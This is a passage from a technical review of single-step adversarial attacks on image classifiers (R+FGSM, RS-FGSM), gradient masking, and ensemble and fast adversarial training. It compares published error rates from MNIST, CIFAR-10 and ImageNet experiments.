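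This fits the MNIST loss surfaces in the first version of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues. The trained network's loss rose sharply along its own gradient very close to the image, but hardly changed further out. If the distorted region is that small, even modest noise should be enough to leave it. This isn't guaranteed, however, and Wiyatno and colleagues claim only that the random step increases the chance of finding a direction that escapes the masking.

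### Other random starts

Tramèr and colleagues call R+FGSM a single-step variant of PGD. Both attacks begin with noise and then follow gradients, but they draw the noise differently. R+FGSM's noise moves every pixel by exactly α, so it always starts at a corner of a smaller box around the image, whereas PGD can start anywhere in the full box. PGD's step size is also a free choice, so some pixels may leave the box and need clipping.

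Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, took the uniform start and combined it with one long step. Their attack, RS-FGSM, became the basis of a fast method of adversarial training. With $\eta$ for the uniform noise and Π again for clipping, the perturbation is

$$\delta = \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x + \eta, y))\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon).$$

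This is the formula for one-step PGD, and RS-FGSM differs only in its step size. Wong and colleagues recommend α = 1.25ε. The step can be larger than the allowed perturbation ε only because the result is clipped. Here α is the size of the gradient step, whereas in R+FGSM it is the size of the noise.

A linear loss again gives a simple way to compare the attacks. Where the gradient is positive, the uniform start and the step take a pixel to η + α or to ε, whichever is smaller. On average that is

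$$\varepsilon - \frac{(2\varepsilon - \alpha)^2}{4\varepsilon}.$$

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* gives a formula for the perturbation's Euclidean length after a uniform start. For an image with $d$ pixel values the average length is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}},$$

and very close to this when $d$ is large. The table applies both formulas, and the corresponding calculation for R+FGSM.

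| Attack | Start | Gradient step | Gain on a linear loss (FGSM = 1) | Euclidean length (FGSM = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the image | ε | 1 | 1 |
| R+FGSM, α = ε/2 | corner of a half-size box | ε/2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| One-step PGD with a short step | uniform in the box | ε/4 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| RS-FGSM with a full step | uniform in the box | ε | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| RS-FGSM as recommended | uniform in the box | 1.25ε | 0.86 | 0.89 |

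RS-FGSM leaves much less of the budget unused than R+FGSM does at α = ε/2, because its step is long enough to outweigh the noise. With α = 1.25ε, about 62% of pixels end at the edge of the box and the rest end at least a quarter of the way there, all in the direction of the gradient step. On the one-pixel loss above, RS-FGSM reaches a mean loss of about 2.8, compared with 2.25 for R+FGSM. It fails outright in one case in ten, when the uniform noise falls on the misleading slope near the image. With hundreds of pixels this practically never happens, because the noise would have to be small in every pixel at once.

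Wong and colleagues' paper has an error in its formula for R+FGSM's random start. The paper correctly describes the start as a point on the surface of a hypercube, but the formula omits the sign function and adds normal noise multiplied by ε/2. Implemented as written, without clipping, it would put about one pixel in six outside the budget after the gradient step.

### Software that uses the same name

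Some published results for "RFGSM" may come from a multi-step attack. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) documents a widely available library of attacks for PyTorch networks. The library's RFGSM function takes the random step once and then repeats the gradient step, with a new gradient and clipping each time. Kim's usage example sets two steps. The online documentation lists a default of ten, even though it identifies the attack as the R+FGSM of Tramèr and colleagues. To get their algorithm, the user has to set the number of steps to one.

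The documentation also calls the parameter alpha the step size, but in Kim's formula the gradient step is ε − α, so lowering alpha makes each step larger. With the defaults of 8/255 for ε and 2/255 for alpha, the noise is 2/255 and each of the ten gradient steps is 6/255.

The difference matters when someone uses the attack to diagnose gradient masking. If a network resists FGSM but fails against ten-step RFGSM, the cause could be the random start or the nine extra gradients. The same library offers RS-FGSM as a single-step attack called FFGSM. The library's PGD function uses a random start and ten steps of 2/255 by default. Reducing it to one step without increasing the step size gives the weak attack in the third row of the table above.

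Other software follows the original attack more closely. The attack class in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.rand_fgsm_attack* (Villalba, 2020) requires alpha to be smaller than ε and has no setting for the number of steps. Because implementations differ, the number of gradients computed per image is a more reliable guide to how a reported result was produced than the name of the attack.

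## How strong is R+FGSM compared with other attacks?

Kurakin and colleagues reported that training on any one-step attack made a network more robust to all the one-step attacks they tested. But the gradient-based attacks among these all compute the gradient at the original image. R+Step-LL also uses one gradient, computed at a randomly perturbed image instead, and it more than doubled the error rate on their own ImageNet network.

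### One gradient on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues compared three attacks on 10,000 test images, with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2 for R+Step-LL. The table gives top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong.

| Network | Step-LL (1 gradient) | R+Step-LL (1 gradient) | Two-step Iter-LL (2 gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| v3adv | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
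| IRv2adv | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

With 10,000 images, the sampling error is at most about one percentage point either way, so the differences within each row are too large to come from the choice of images.

Adversarial training lowers Inception v3's error rate by 43 percentage points when measured with Step-LL, but by only 15 when measured with R+Step-LL. For some of the extra mistakes R+Step-LL causes, the correct class isn't even among the network's five best guesses. In the first version of the paper, the random step raised v3adv's top-5 error, which counts only such mistakes, from 9.0% to 37.2%.

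The random step has less effect on both Inception ResNet v2 networks. It adds 16 points to the error rate of IRv2adv, instead of 38, and raises the undefended network's error rate from about 51% to 56%. In both families, the random step adds more than three times as many errors on the adversarially trained network as on the undefended one, which is the pattern gradient masking would produce.

### "Worse than random directions"

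Tramèr and colleagues conclude from the v3adv row that the network's local gradients are "worse than random directions" for finding adversarial examples. They base this on a comparison of R+Step-LL and two-step Iter-LL, which differ only in the direction of their first half-step. On v3adv, the error rate was 6.5 percentage points higher with the random direction than with the gradient.

The random direction was also at a disadvantage in this comparison, because R+Step-LL used one gradient instead of two. Running it again from a second random start would have made the number of gradients equal, and could only have raised the 64.8%.

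Random noise alone does very little damage to v3adv, and the second step causes nearly all the damage in R+Step-LL. The result shows that, for a first step of this length, noise gives the second step a better starting point than the gradient does.

The claim also holds for only one of the two adversarially trained networks. On IRv2adv, two gradient steps beat R+Step-LL by 4 points, and on the undefended Inception v3 they beat it by 6. IRv2adv's gradient is misleading enough to weaken a single full-length step, but it is still more useful than a random direction. With only one adversarially trained network showing each result, we can't tell which is typical or whether network size affects the outcome.

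### MNIST gives a cleaner contrast

Tramèr and colleagues ran FGSM and R+FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.3, against ordinary and FGSM-trained networks of each architecture. The table gives the error rates.

| Architecture | Ordinary, FGSM | Ordinary, R+FGSM | FGSM-trained, FGSM | FGSM-trained, R+FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.7% | 69.7% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| B | 85.0% | 86.0% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| B without input dropout | 75.7% | 74.1% | 4.3% | 40.6% |
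| C | 81.8% | 81.8% | 3.7% | 17.1% |
| D | 92.4% | 95.4% | 25.5% | 47.5% |

The random step makes little difference on the ordinary networks, and on B without dropout it slightly weakens the attack. On four of the five adversarially trained networks, it adds 13 to 36 points. This is stronger evidence of gradient masking than the ImageNet results, because the random step barely helps against ordinary networks here, so almost none of the gain on the adversarially trained networks has to be discounted.

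The exception is B with input dropout, where the two attacks are equally effective to within sampling error. It was also the only trained network to pass the transfer test, so two different tests indicate that its gradients are not badly masked. Without the dropout, the same architecture has the largest change in the table rather than the smallest.

The first version of the paper reports a larger effect for architecture A. Adding the random step raised the FGSM-trained network's error rate from 3.6% to 34.1%, with α = 0.05. In the final version, the error rate rose from 2.2% to 14.8%, but the paper doesn't give α for MNIST, and the network was trained for 12 epochs instead of 6. The smaller effect could come from a different α, the longer training or simply from training a new network, and the published figures aren't enough to tell these causes apart. The random step multiplies the error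 rate several times over in both versions, but the resulting error rate isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

### The random step does not help transfer

R+Step-LL is stronger than Step-LL against the network it is computed on, but weaker against other networks. These error rates come from the first version of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, again with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2.

| Network attacked | Network used to make the images | Step-LL | R+Step-LL |
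|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 43.8% | 42.8% |
| Inception v4 | Inception v3 | 39.2% | 37.5% |
| v3adv | Inception v4 | 36.5% | 30.8% |
| v3adv | Inception v3 | 35.8% | 30.9% |
| Inception v3 | v3adv | 36.4% | 26.7% |
| Inception v4 | v3adv | 31.1% | 23.0% |

When adversarial images are transferred between ordinary networks, the random step lowers the error rate by only a point or two. R+Step-LL still transfers much better between these networks than the 20-step Iter-LL attack of Kurakin and colleagues, which caused errors on only 27% to 31% of images transferred between the same two architectures. The random step lowers the error rate more when one of the networks is adversarially trained. On v3adv, images from Inception v4 raise the error rate above its clean level by 14.5 points with Step-LL and 8.8 with R+Step-LL.

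R+Step-LL images made on v3adv transfer even less well than Step-LL images made on it, but they fool v3adv itself 64% of the time. Poor transfer alone therefore doesn't show that images are harmless, and the diagnosis of gradient masking on v3adv also depends on Step-LL being weak against v3adv itself.

On MNIST, where α was only 0.05, the pattern is less regular. The random step reduced the error rate for every attack crafted on the ordinary network B, for example from 18.2% to 12.4% when the target was the FGSM-trained A. But it slightly increased the error rate in three of the six transfers between A, its FGSM-trained version and B. Tramèr and colleagues' claim that the randomised attack transfers less well holds for ImageNet and for attacks crafted on B on MNIST, but it is too general as stated.

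R+FGSM is mainly a white-box attack. On ImageNet, a black-box attacker who makes adversarial images on another network does at least as well with plain Step-LL as with R+FGSM. The attacker could instead estimate the target's gradient through queries, but Tramèr and colleagues say this would take more than 130,000 queries for a single ImageNet image.

White-box R+Step-LL causes a higher error rate than transferred R+Step-LL images on all five ImageNet networks that Tramèr and colleagues compared. On v3adv, the white-box attack reaches 64.8%, while R+Step-LL images from other networks reach no more than 34%. White-box Step-LL did not beat transferred images on v3adv.

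### What more gradients add

Kurakin and colleagues had already shown in 2016 that attacks with many small steps defeat a network trained on Step-LL. Their multi-step attacks change each pixel by 1 per step on the 0–255 scale and take ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever is smaller. The table shows how much computation Iter-LL takes and the error rates it caused on 50,000 images.

| ε | Gradients for Iter-LL | Trained network, Step-LL | Trained network, Iter-LL | Ordinary network, Iter-LL |
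|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 26.5% | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 5 | 26.0% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| 8 | 10 | 25.5% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| 16 | 20 | 26.1% | 98.5% | 99.3% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training lowers the error rate by less than one percentage point under Iter-LL, compared with 43 points under Step-LL and 15 under R+Step-LL. I-FGSM, the true-class version of Iter-LL, causes fewer errors but makes adversarial training look slightly harmful. With 20 steps, it fooled the adversarially trained network, v3adv, on 76.8% of images and the ordinary one on 74.1%. On v3adv, R+Step-LL comes within 12 points of I-FGSM's error rate using one gradient computation instead of 20, but it falls 34 points short of Iter-LL's.

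More surprisingly, the first row of the table shows that Iter-LL with two or three gradients and ε = 2/256 causes more errors than R+Step-LL does with eight times the perturbation budget. It also causes more errors than two-step Iter-LL at ε = 16/256, which moves every pixel by 8 units per step. The gradients near an image are evidently of some use to an attacker who takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The finding that v3adv's gradients are worse than random directions applies to a first step of 8 units, and these results give no reason to extend it to a step of 1 unit.

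They may also mean that R+Step-LL at α = ε/2 uses more noise than it needs. If the gradient is already informative one or two units from the image, a smaller random step would be enough and would leave more of the budget for the gradient step. This is a guess because it combines separate experiments on two attacks that leave the distorted region differently. The short-step attack follows the gradient out, while R+Step-LL moves in a random direction.

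Short gradient steps got stuck in the earlier one-pixel example. But on v3adv, whose inputs have hundreds of thousands of pixel values, an attack that takes enough short steps almost always finds a misclassified image.

Mądry and colleagues found the same weakness on smaller images. They trained MNIST networks on FGSM at ε = 0.3 and CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, and found no robustness to PGD. These networks also did badly on clean images, unlike those of Tramèr and colleagues, who kept clean images in the training data. For smaller ε, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to land near the points that PGD finds, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train on.

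Their PGD-trained networks show what extra gradients do when a network is much more robust:

| Network | Attack | Gradients for each image | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 4.4% |
| | PGD-40 | 40 | 6.8% |
| | PGD-100, best of 20 starts | 2,000 | 10.7% |
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 43.9% |
| | PGD-7 | 7 | 50.0% |
| | PGD-20 | 20 | 54.2% |

On the PGD-trained networks, the error rate rises gradually as attacks get stronger. On CIFAR-10, using 20 gradients instead of 1 raises it by 10 points. On the ImageNet network trained with Step-LL, switching from Step-LL to 20-step Iter-LL raises it by 72 points. The datasets and budgets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A single FGSM result gives a rough idea of how robust the PGD-trained networks are, but it greatly overstates the robustness of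 the network trained with Step-LL.

### Cheap to run, but only a lower bound

The computation R+FGSM saves is not a strong reason to test a network with it alone. A 20-step attack on 10,000 images takes 200,000 gradients, less than 0.2% of the number that Kurakin and colleagues computed for attacks during a single training run. Using one gradient per image instead of 20 matters during training, where the attack runs on every batch, but makes little difference in a final test.

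R+FGSM and FGSM each compute one gradient per image, which makes the comparison between them fair. When a 20-step attack breaks a network that resists FGSM, the extra computation could be the whole explanation. But if R+FGSM does much better than FGSM, the reason must be either where it computes the gradient or the shorter step it then takes. Tramèr and colleagues tested the shorter step separately and ruled it out. So one additional gradient per image can be enough to show that a claim of robustness to one-step attacks is false.

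An attack's failure is much less informative than its success. The error rate under any attack is only a lower bound on the share of images that some permitted change would make the network misclassify. R+Step-LL's error rate on v3adv shows that this share is at least 64.8% on the images tested. Judging by its error rate on the full test set, 20-step Iter-LL probably fools the network on nearly all of the other 35.2% too.

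R+FGSM can even miss errors that a black-box attacker would find. On the FGSM-trained version of MNIST architecture C, it raised the error rate from 3.7% to 17.1%. But plain FGSM images that Tramèr and colleagues made on architecture B, without access to C's gradients, fooled the same network 29.3% of the time, so the random step had exposed only some of the errors that C's own gradients concealed. Images made on D and on B without dropout each fooled it about 22% of the time.

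## Does training on other networks' attacks remove the masking?

In single-step training, a network can lower its loss by weakening its own training attack. Training on PGD makes this harder but requires many more gradient computations. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which needs less computation and generates some of the attacked images using other networks. The network being trained can't weaken those attacks because they don't depend on its weights.

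### How the training works

The trainer starts with a few ordinary networks and freezes their weights. For each batch of images, the trainer then does the following.

1. Pick a source at random from the frozen networks and the network in training.
2. Use the source's gradients to turn half of the batch into Step-LL images.
3. Train the network on both halves of the batch with the correct labels.

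The network in training can lower its loss on attacks made from a frozen network only by classifying the attacked images correctly. The method also uses attacks made from the network in training, and misleading gradients still lower the loss on those. It therefore reduces the pressure towards masking without removing it.

The frozen networks' gradients never change, so the trainer can compute them once and reuse them. With three frozen networks, only one batch in four then needs new attack gradients. However, Tramèr and colleagues needed 280 passes through ImageNet to train Inception v3 this way, compared with 187 for v3adv. If an attack gradient takes as much computation as a training step on the same image, the full run takes slightly more computation than ordinary Step-LL training, even though each batch takes less on average.

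They trained three networks. The first, v3adv-ens3, is an Inception v3 trained on attacks from three sources: itself, a frozen Inception v3 and a frozen 50-layer ResNet v2. The second, v3adv-ens4, adds a frozen Inception ResNet v2 as a fourth source. The third, IRv2adv-ens, is an Inception ResNet v2 whose frozen sources are Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2.

### A bound and its condition

A black-box attacker will probably use a network that wasn't among the training sources. Tramèr and colleagues therefore borrowed a theorem from domain adaptation, which studies models trained on data from some sources and used on data from another. Informally, a network that resists attacks from the frozen networks has bounded error on a future black-box attack if that attack is not "much stronger" on average than the training attacks.

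In the formal version, $N$ is the number of training images. With probability at least $1-p$, every network $h$ in a given family satisfies

$$L_{future}(h) \le L_{train}(h) + D + 2C_N + O\big(\sqrt{\ln(1/p)/N}\big).$$

Here $L_{future}$ is the expected loss under the future attack, and $L_{train}$ is the average loss on the attacks from the frozen networks. $C_N$ measures how easily the family can fit random labels, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The discrepancy, $D$, measures how much the future attack differs from the frozen networks' attacks. For each frozen source, some pair of networks in the family has the largest change in its rate of agreement between that source's images and the future attack's images. $D$ is the average of these largest changes over the sources.

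For large networks, the bound is probably too loose to guarantee anything useful. If the family contains two networks that agree on the training attacks but disagree on the future attack, the discrepancy is close to its maximum of 1. A very expressive family is likely to contain such a pair, and the argument for degenerate minima assumes a very expressive family. The theorem is more useful for showing that the method depends on future attacks resembling the training attacks. It gives no guarantee against white-box attacks.

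### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues made black-box test images with three networks left out of training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They ran five attacks on each network and on all three at once, 20 in total. The table gives top-1 error at ε = 16/256.

| Network | Clean images | White-box Step-LL | Worst of 20 black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
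| v3adv | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| v3adv-ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| v3adv-ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| IRv2adv | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| IRv2adv-ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Compared with clean images, the worst black-box attack raises the error rate by 19 points for v3adv but only 9 for v3adv-ens4. For Inception ResNet v2, the increase falls from 15 points to 7. Training on other networks' attacks lowers accuracy on clean images, relative to Step-LL training, by about 2 points for Inception v3 and less than half a point for Inception ResNet v2.

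There is also less sign of masking. On v3adv-ens4, unlike on v3adv, the error rate under white-box Step-LL is 10 points higher than under the strongest black-box attack. The strongest black-box attack still causes more errors on v3adv-ens3, by 4 points, and on IRv2adv-ens, by 1 point, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets the strongest of 20 black-box attacks against a single white-box attack.

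The approximation ratio, the share of the multi-step loss that Step-LL reaches, also recovers. It is 13% on v3adv-ens3 and 18% on v3adv-ens4, compared with 7% on v3adv and 19% on ordinary Inception v3. On IRv2adv-ens it is 14%, up from 8%. Two-step Iter-LL again beats R+Step-LL on the ensemble-trained networks, so a first step along the gradient works better than a random one.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute v3adv-ens4's high error rate under white-box Step-LL to its training, in which the network generated its own adversarial examples for only a quarter of the batches, compared with a third for v3adv-ens3. Reduced masking could also account for some of the error, because a one-step attack should do more damage when the gradient is more informative.

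### Informative gradients, little robustness

Restoring informative gradients doesn't by itself make a network robust, since an ordinary network has informative gradients and almost no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues state that their ensemble-trained networks do about as badly as v3adv against white-box R+Step-LL and Iter-LL, where v3adv's error rates are about 65% and 98%. They don't give the error rates for the ensemble-trained networks.

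*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reports that, under the strongest white-box attack on ImageNet, accuracy was 1.3% with ensemble adversarial training, 1.5% with the Step-LL training of Kurakin and colleagues, and 0.7% with ordinary training. By this measure, ensemble training added almost nothing to white-box robustness.

The MNIST results show that the masking doesn't always go away either. With three frozen networks, architecture C had 3.6% error on FGSM images made from its own gradients, but an average of 8.4% over 12 black-box attacks and 14.5% on the worst of them. With one frozen network, the figures were 1.9%, 10.7% and 17.2%. In both cases the average black-box attack fooled C more often than FGSM on its own gradients did, so C still fails the transfer test. Both worst-case errors are lower than the 29.3% that C had after plain FGSM training.

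Architecture D's worst black-box error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% when it trained on attacks from one frozen network, but fell to 29.8% with three. For architecture A, using either one or three reduced the worst black-box error from 10.8% to about 6.5%, roughly the same as the error on A's own FGSM images.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a competition at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference to test defences against attacks by independent teams. The organisers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence, with ε between 4 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, and scored each defence by its average accuracy over all attacks (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). The attacks could not query the defences.

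IRv2adv-ens came first of 70 submissions in the first development round, with a score of 95.3% against 89.9% for the runner-up. The images were deliberately easy, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly without any attack, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by less than 3 points on average. The result was good evidence that the network resisted the attacks that teams had ready in August 2017.

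Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, so attackers could compute gradients on it directly. In the October final, the only round that decided the winners, IRv2adv-ens took part as a baseline and came 56th of 107. Its accuracy averaged 77.3% but was 1.9% under the most damaging attack. The attacks had also improved and the organisers used new images, so it's hard to say how much of the fall came from each change.

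Many of the best final submissions processed images before passing them to the published network. The runner-up randomly resized and padded each image. Another team, which randomly perturbed the images, came 24th on average but had the highest worst-case accuracy of any defence, 53.6%, compared with 11.8% for the winner. Tramèr and colleagues say that defences incorporating ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case.

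That comparison is weak support for their method. The winning team's paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), lists two ensemble-trained networks among the four behind its denoisers, so the winner also used the method. Since IRv2adv-ens alone scored only 1.9% in the worst case, most of the 53.6% must have come from the random perturbation. An attacker who planned for the perturbation might have done much better.

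### Later transfer attacks

The black-box attacks in the ImageNet tests were not very strong. One-step FGSM transferred best, and attacking all three left-out networks together was no more effective than attacking them separately. Three later methods made multi-step attacks transfer much better.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients to I-FGSM:

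$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

With μ = 1, each step follows the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. This keeps the direction steadier and makes the attack less likely to stop at a local peak that only the source network has. The attack, MI-FGSM, won both attack tracks of the competition.

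In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) randomly resized and padded the image before computing some of the gradients. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, which makes it less specific to the source network.

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, aimed directly at defended networks, which they found to rely on different regions of an image from undefended ones. They looked for a perturbation that raises the loss on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be expensive, but a convolutional network's gradient changes little when the image moves by a few pixels. The attacker can therefore compute one gradient and blur it with a kernel $W$ that gives small shifts more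 weight. The one-step version is

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

The table shows how often attacks crafted only on undefended networks fooled the three ensemble-trained networks. For attacks that used a single source network, the row gives the source that worked best against IRv2adv-ens.

| Attack | Source networks | v3adv-ens3 | v3adv-ens4 | IRv2adv-ens | Reported by |
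|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ResNet v2 (152 layers) | 14.6% | 13.2% | 7.5% | Dong and colleagues (2017) |
| Momentum | Inception ResNet v2 | 26.1% | 20.9% | 15.7% | Dong and colleagues (2017) |
| Momentum and input diversity | ResNet v2 (152 layers) | 35.2% | 29.4% | 19.0% | Xie and colleagues |
| Momentum | four networks | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% | Dong and colleagues (2019) |
| Input diversity | four networks | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% | Dong and colleagues (2019) |
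| Input diversity, translation-invariant | four networks | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% | Dong and colleagues (2019) |

The perturbation budget is 16 on the 0–255 scale, except in the row from Xie and colleagues, where it is 15. The papers use different sets of images, so small differences between their figures mean little. The 2017 and 2018 figures also exclude images that the networks misclassify without an attack, whereas the error rates from Tramèr and colleagues include them. With those images excluded, the strongest black-box attack in Tramèr and colleagues' tests would fool the two Inception v3 networks on roughly 12% to 14% of images and IRv2adv-ens on about 9%. These rates are close to those in the FGSM row, so Tramèr and colleagues' measurements seem sound for the attacks they tried.

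Some apparent black-box successes in these papers gave the attacker extra help. The momentum attack fooled v3adv-ens4 40.3% of the time when it used six source networks, but two of the six were the other ensemble-trained networks. The 2019 attack needs only undefended source networks.

The source network also matters. Kannan and colleagues attacked a network they had trained on multi-step attacks, with an added penalty for giving different outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image. Images transferred from it reduced the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. Kannan and colleagues suspect that the multi-step training made the images transfer so well. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports a white-box attack that reduced the source network's own accuracy to 0.6%, so that network was not robust itself.

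Attacks have continued to improve. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports success rates of 89.5% on v3adv-ens3, 90.0% on v3adv-ens4 and 82.5% on IRv2adv-ens, with only Inception v3 and Inception v4 as source models.

The black-box claim holds only in a relative sense, that ensemble-trained networks are harder to fool with transferred images than undefended networks are. The momentum attack from Inception ResNet v2 fooled ordinary Inception v3 69.8% of the time, but v3adv-ens3 only 26.1%. The stronger claim, that robustness to a few frozen networks' one-step attacks would carry over to future black-box attackers, held for less than two years. Later attacks were much stronger than the training attacks, which is the case the theorem's condition excludes.

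The ImageNet networks lack robustness, since white-box multi-step attacks do even more damage to them than these later attacks do. The later successes therefore aren't evidence that masking persists. Researchers still test attacks on these networks, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) lists all three among its "defense models". A high success rate against them is now weak evidence that an attack can defeat a robust network.

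## Does training against a random-start attack give real robustness?

A random start should make it harder for a network to weaken the attack it trains on, because training computes the gradient at a new point each time, and the gradients would have to be misleading over a much larger part of the box. Tramèr and colleagues already had a random-start attack, R+FGSM, and tried training on it in both versions of their paper.

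### Training on R+FGSM

In their first attempt, on MNIST, training on R+FGSM made the network no more robust to R+FGSM or to FGSM, in either the white-box or the black-box setting. They suggested that resisting such a large class of perturbations might require new techniques.

For the final version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues trained architecture A on R+FGSM for 100 epochs, using an approach similar to the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images correctly, but only 18.0% of images attacked with 20-step PGD. Like v3adv, it was robust to its training attack but to little else. Tramèr and colleagues don't report a transfer test for this network, so it isn't clear whether training had masked its gradients or only taught it to recognise R+FGSM images.

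### An earlier success on CIFAR-10

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports a much better result with a random start. It compares three one-step attacks for training on CIFAR-10, each with and without a random start, at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The first is FGSM. The second targets the least likely class, as Step-LL does, and the third targets the "most confusing" class, which is the wrong class the network rates most probable. The table gives the trained networks' accuracy.

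| Training attack | Random start | Clean images | FGSM | 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | no | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 48.0% |
| Least likely class | no | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 36.0% |
| Most confusing class | no | 86.4% | 70.7% | 40.3% |
| Most confusing class | yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 48.4% |

Without a random start, the first two attacks produce extreme label leaking, with higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended targeting the least likely class to avoid label leaking, but doing so doesn't prevent it here. With a random start, both networks lose accuracy under FGSM and gain a lot under PGD, as expected if their gradients have become more informative. Targeting the most confusing class avoids the collapse even without a random start, so randomness isn't the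 only remedy.

In 2018, the network trained on FGSM with a random start kept 42.9% accuracy against a 20-step attack, within 5 points of the 47.6% for a PGD-trained network in the same paper. The paper put more emphasis on perturbing the training labels as well as the images, by moving some of the correct class's probability to the wrong classes. This raised accuracy against the 20-step attack to as much as 66.9%, but the gain disappeared in later testing.

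The random start also stopped preventing gradient masking at larger budgets. One-step training masked gradients on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 12 or 16, and severely on ImageNet at 16, the budget Tramèr and colleagues had used. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* therefore switched to a two-step attack for ImageNet, but a 50-layer ResNet trained this way still kept only 14.9% accuracy under a 10-step attack and 4.0% under 100 steps.

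### The RS-FGSM training loop

Wong and colleagues arrived at the random start through "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues published in 2019. Free training uses each batch several times in a row. Each backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, and the perturbation carries over from one pass to the next, even when a new batch begins. The trained networks resist PGD, even though each update to the perturbation is an FGSM step.

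A perturbation made for one batch has no obvious value as a starting point for different images, so Wong and colleagues guessed that the benefit came simply from starting somewhere other than zero. Their method, RS-FGSM, uses a new random start instead. For each batch, the trainer runs the attack once (uniform random start, one gradient step, clipping), computes the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels, and updates the weights.

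RS-FGSM trains the network only on attacked images. The attack and the weight update each need a backward pass, so an epoch takes about twice the computation of an ordinary one. PGD-7 needs eight backward passes per weight update.

Wong and colleagues also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. They used a learning rate that rises linearly and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs needed, and they did part of the arithmetic at half precision. Both techniques also speed up training that doesn't involve adversarial examples.

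### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. They tested each network using 50-step PGD with 10 random restarts, and averaged the results over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Training method | Step size | Clean images | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12 minutes |
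| RS-FGSM | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| RS-FGSM | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| RS-FGSM | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Free training, same speed-ups | 8/255 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 21 minutes |
| PGD-7, same speed-ups | not given | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Starting from the previous batch's perturbation works nearly as well as starting from noise, which supports Wong and colleagues' guess that non-zero starts help. Training can still fail with a non-zero start. With a step of 16/255, the clipped perturbation always lies at the edge of the allowed box, and robustness falls to zero. Wong and colleagues found that robust accuracy improved with step size up to 10/255 but dropped to zero above 11/255, so the step size they recommend is close to the sizes at which training fails.

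They traced the zeros to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness during training. To recover some of that robustness, they ran a 5-step PGD attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under the attack dropped. This gave 38.86% robust accuracy for FGSM started from zero perturbation and 40.38% for RS-FGSM with the 16/255 step, but accuracy on clean images was only about 71%.

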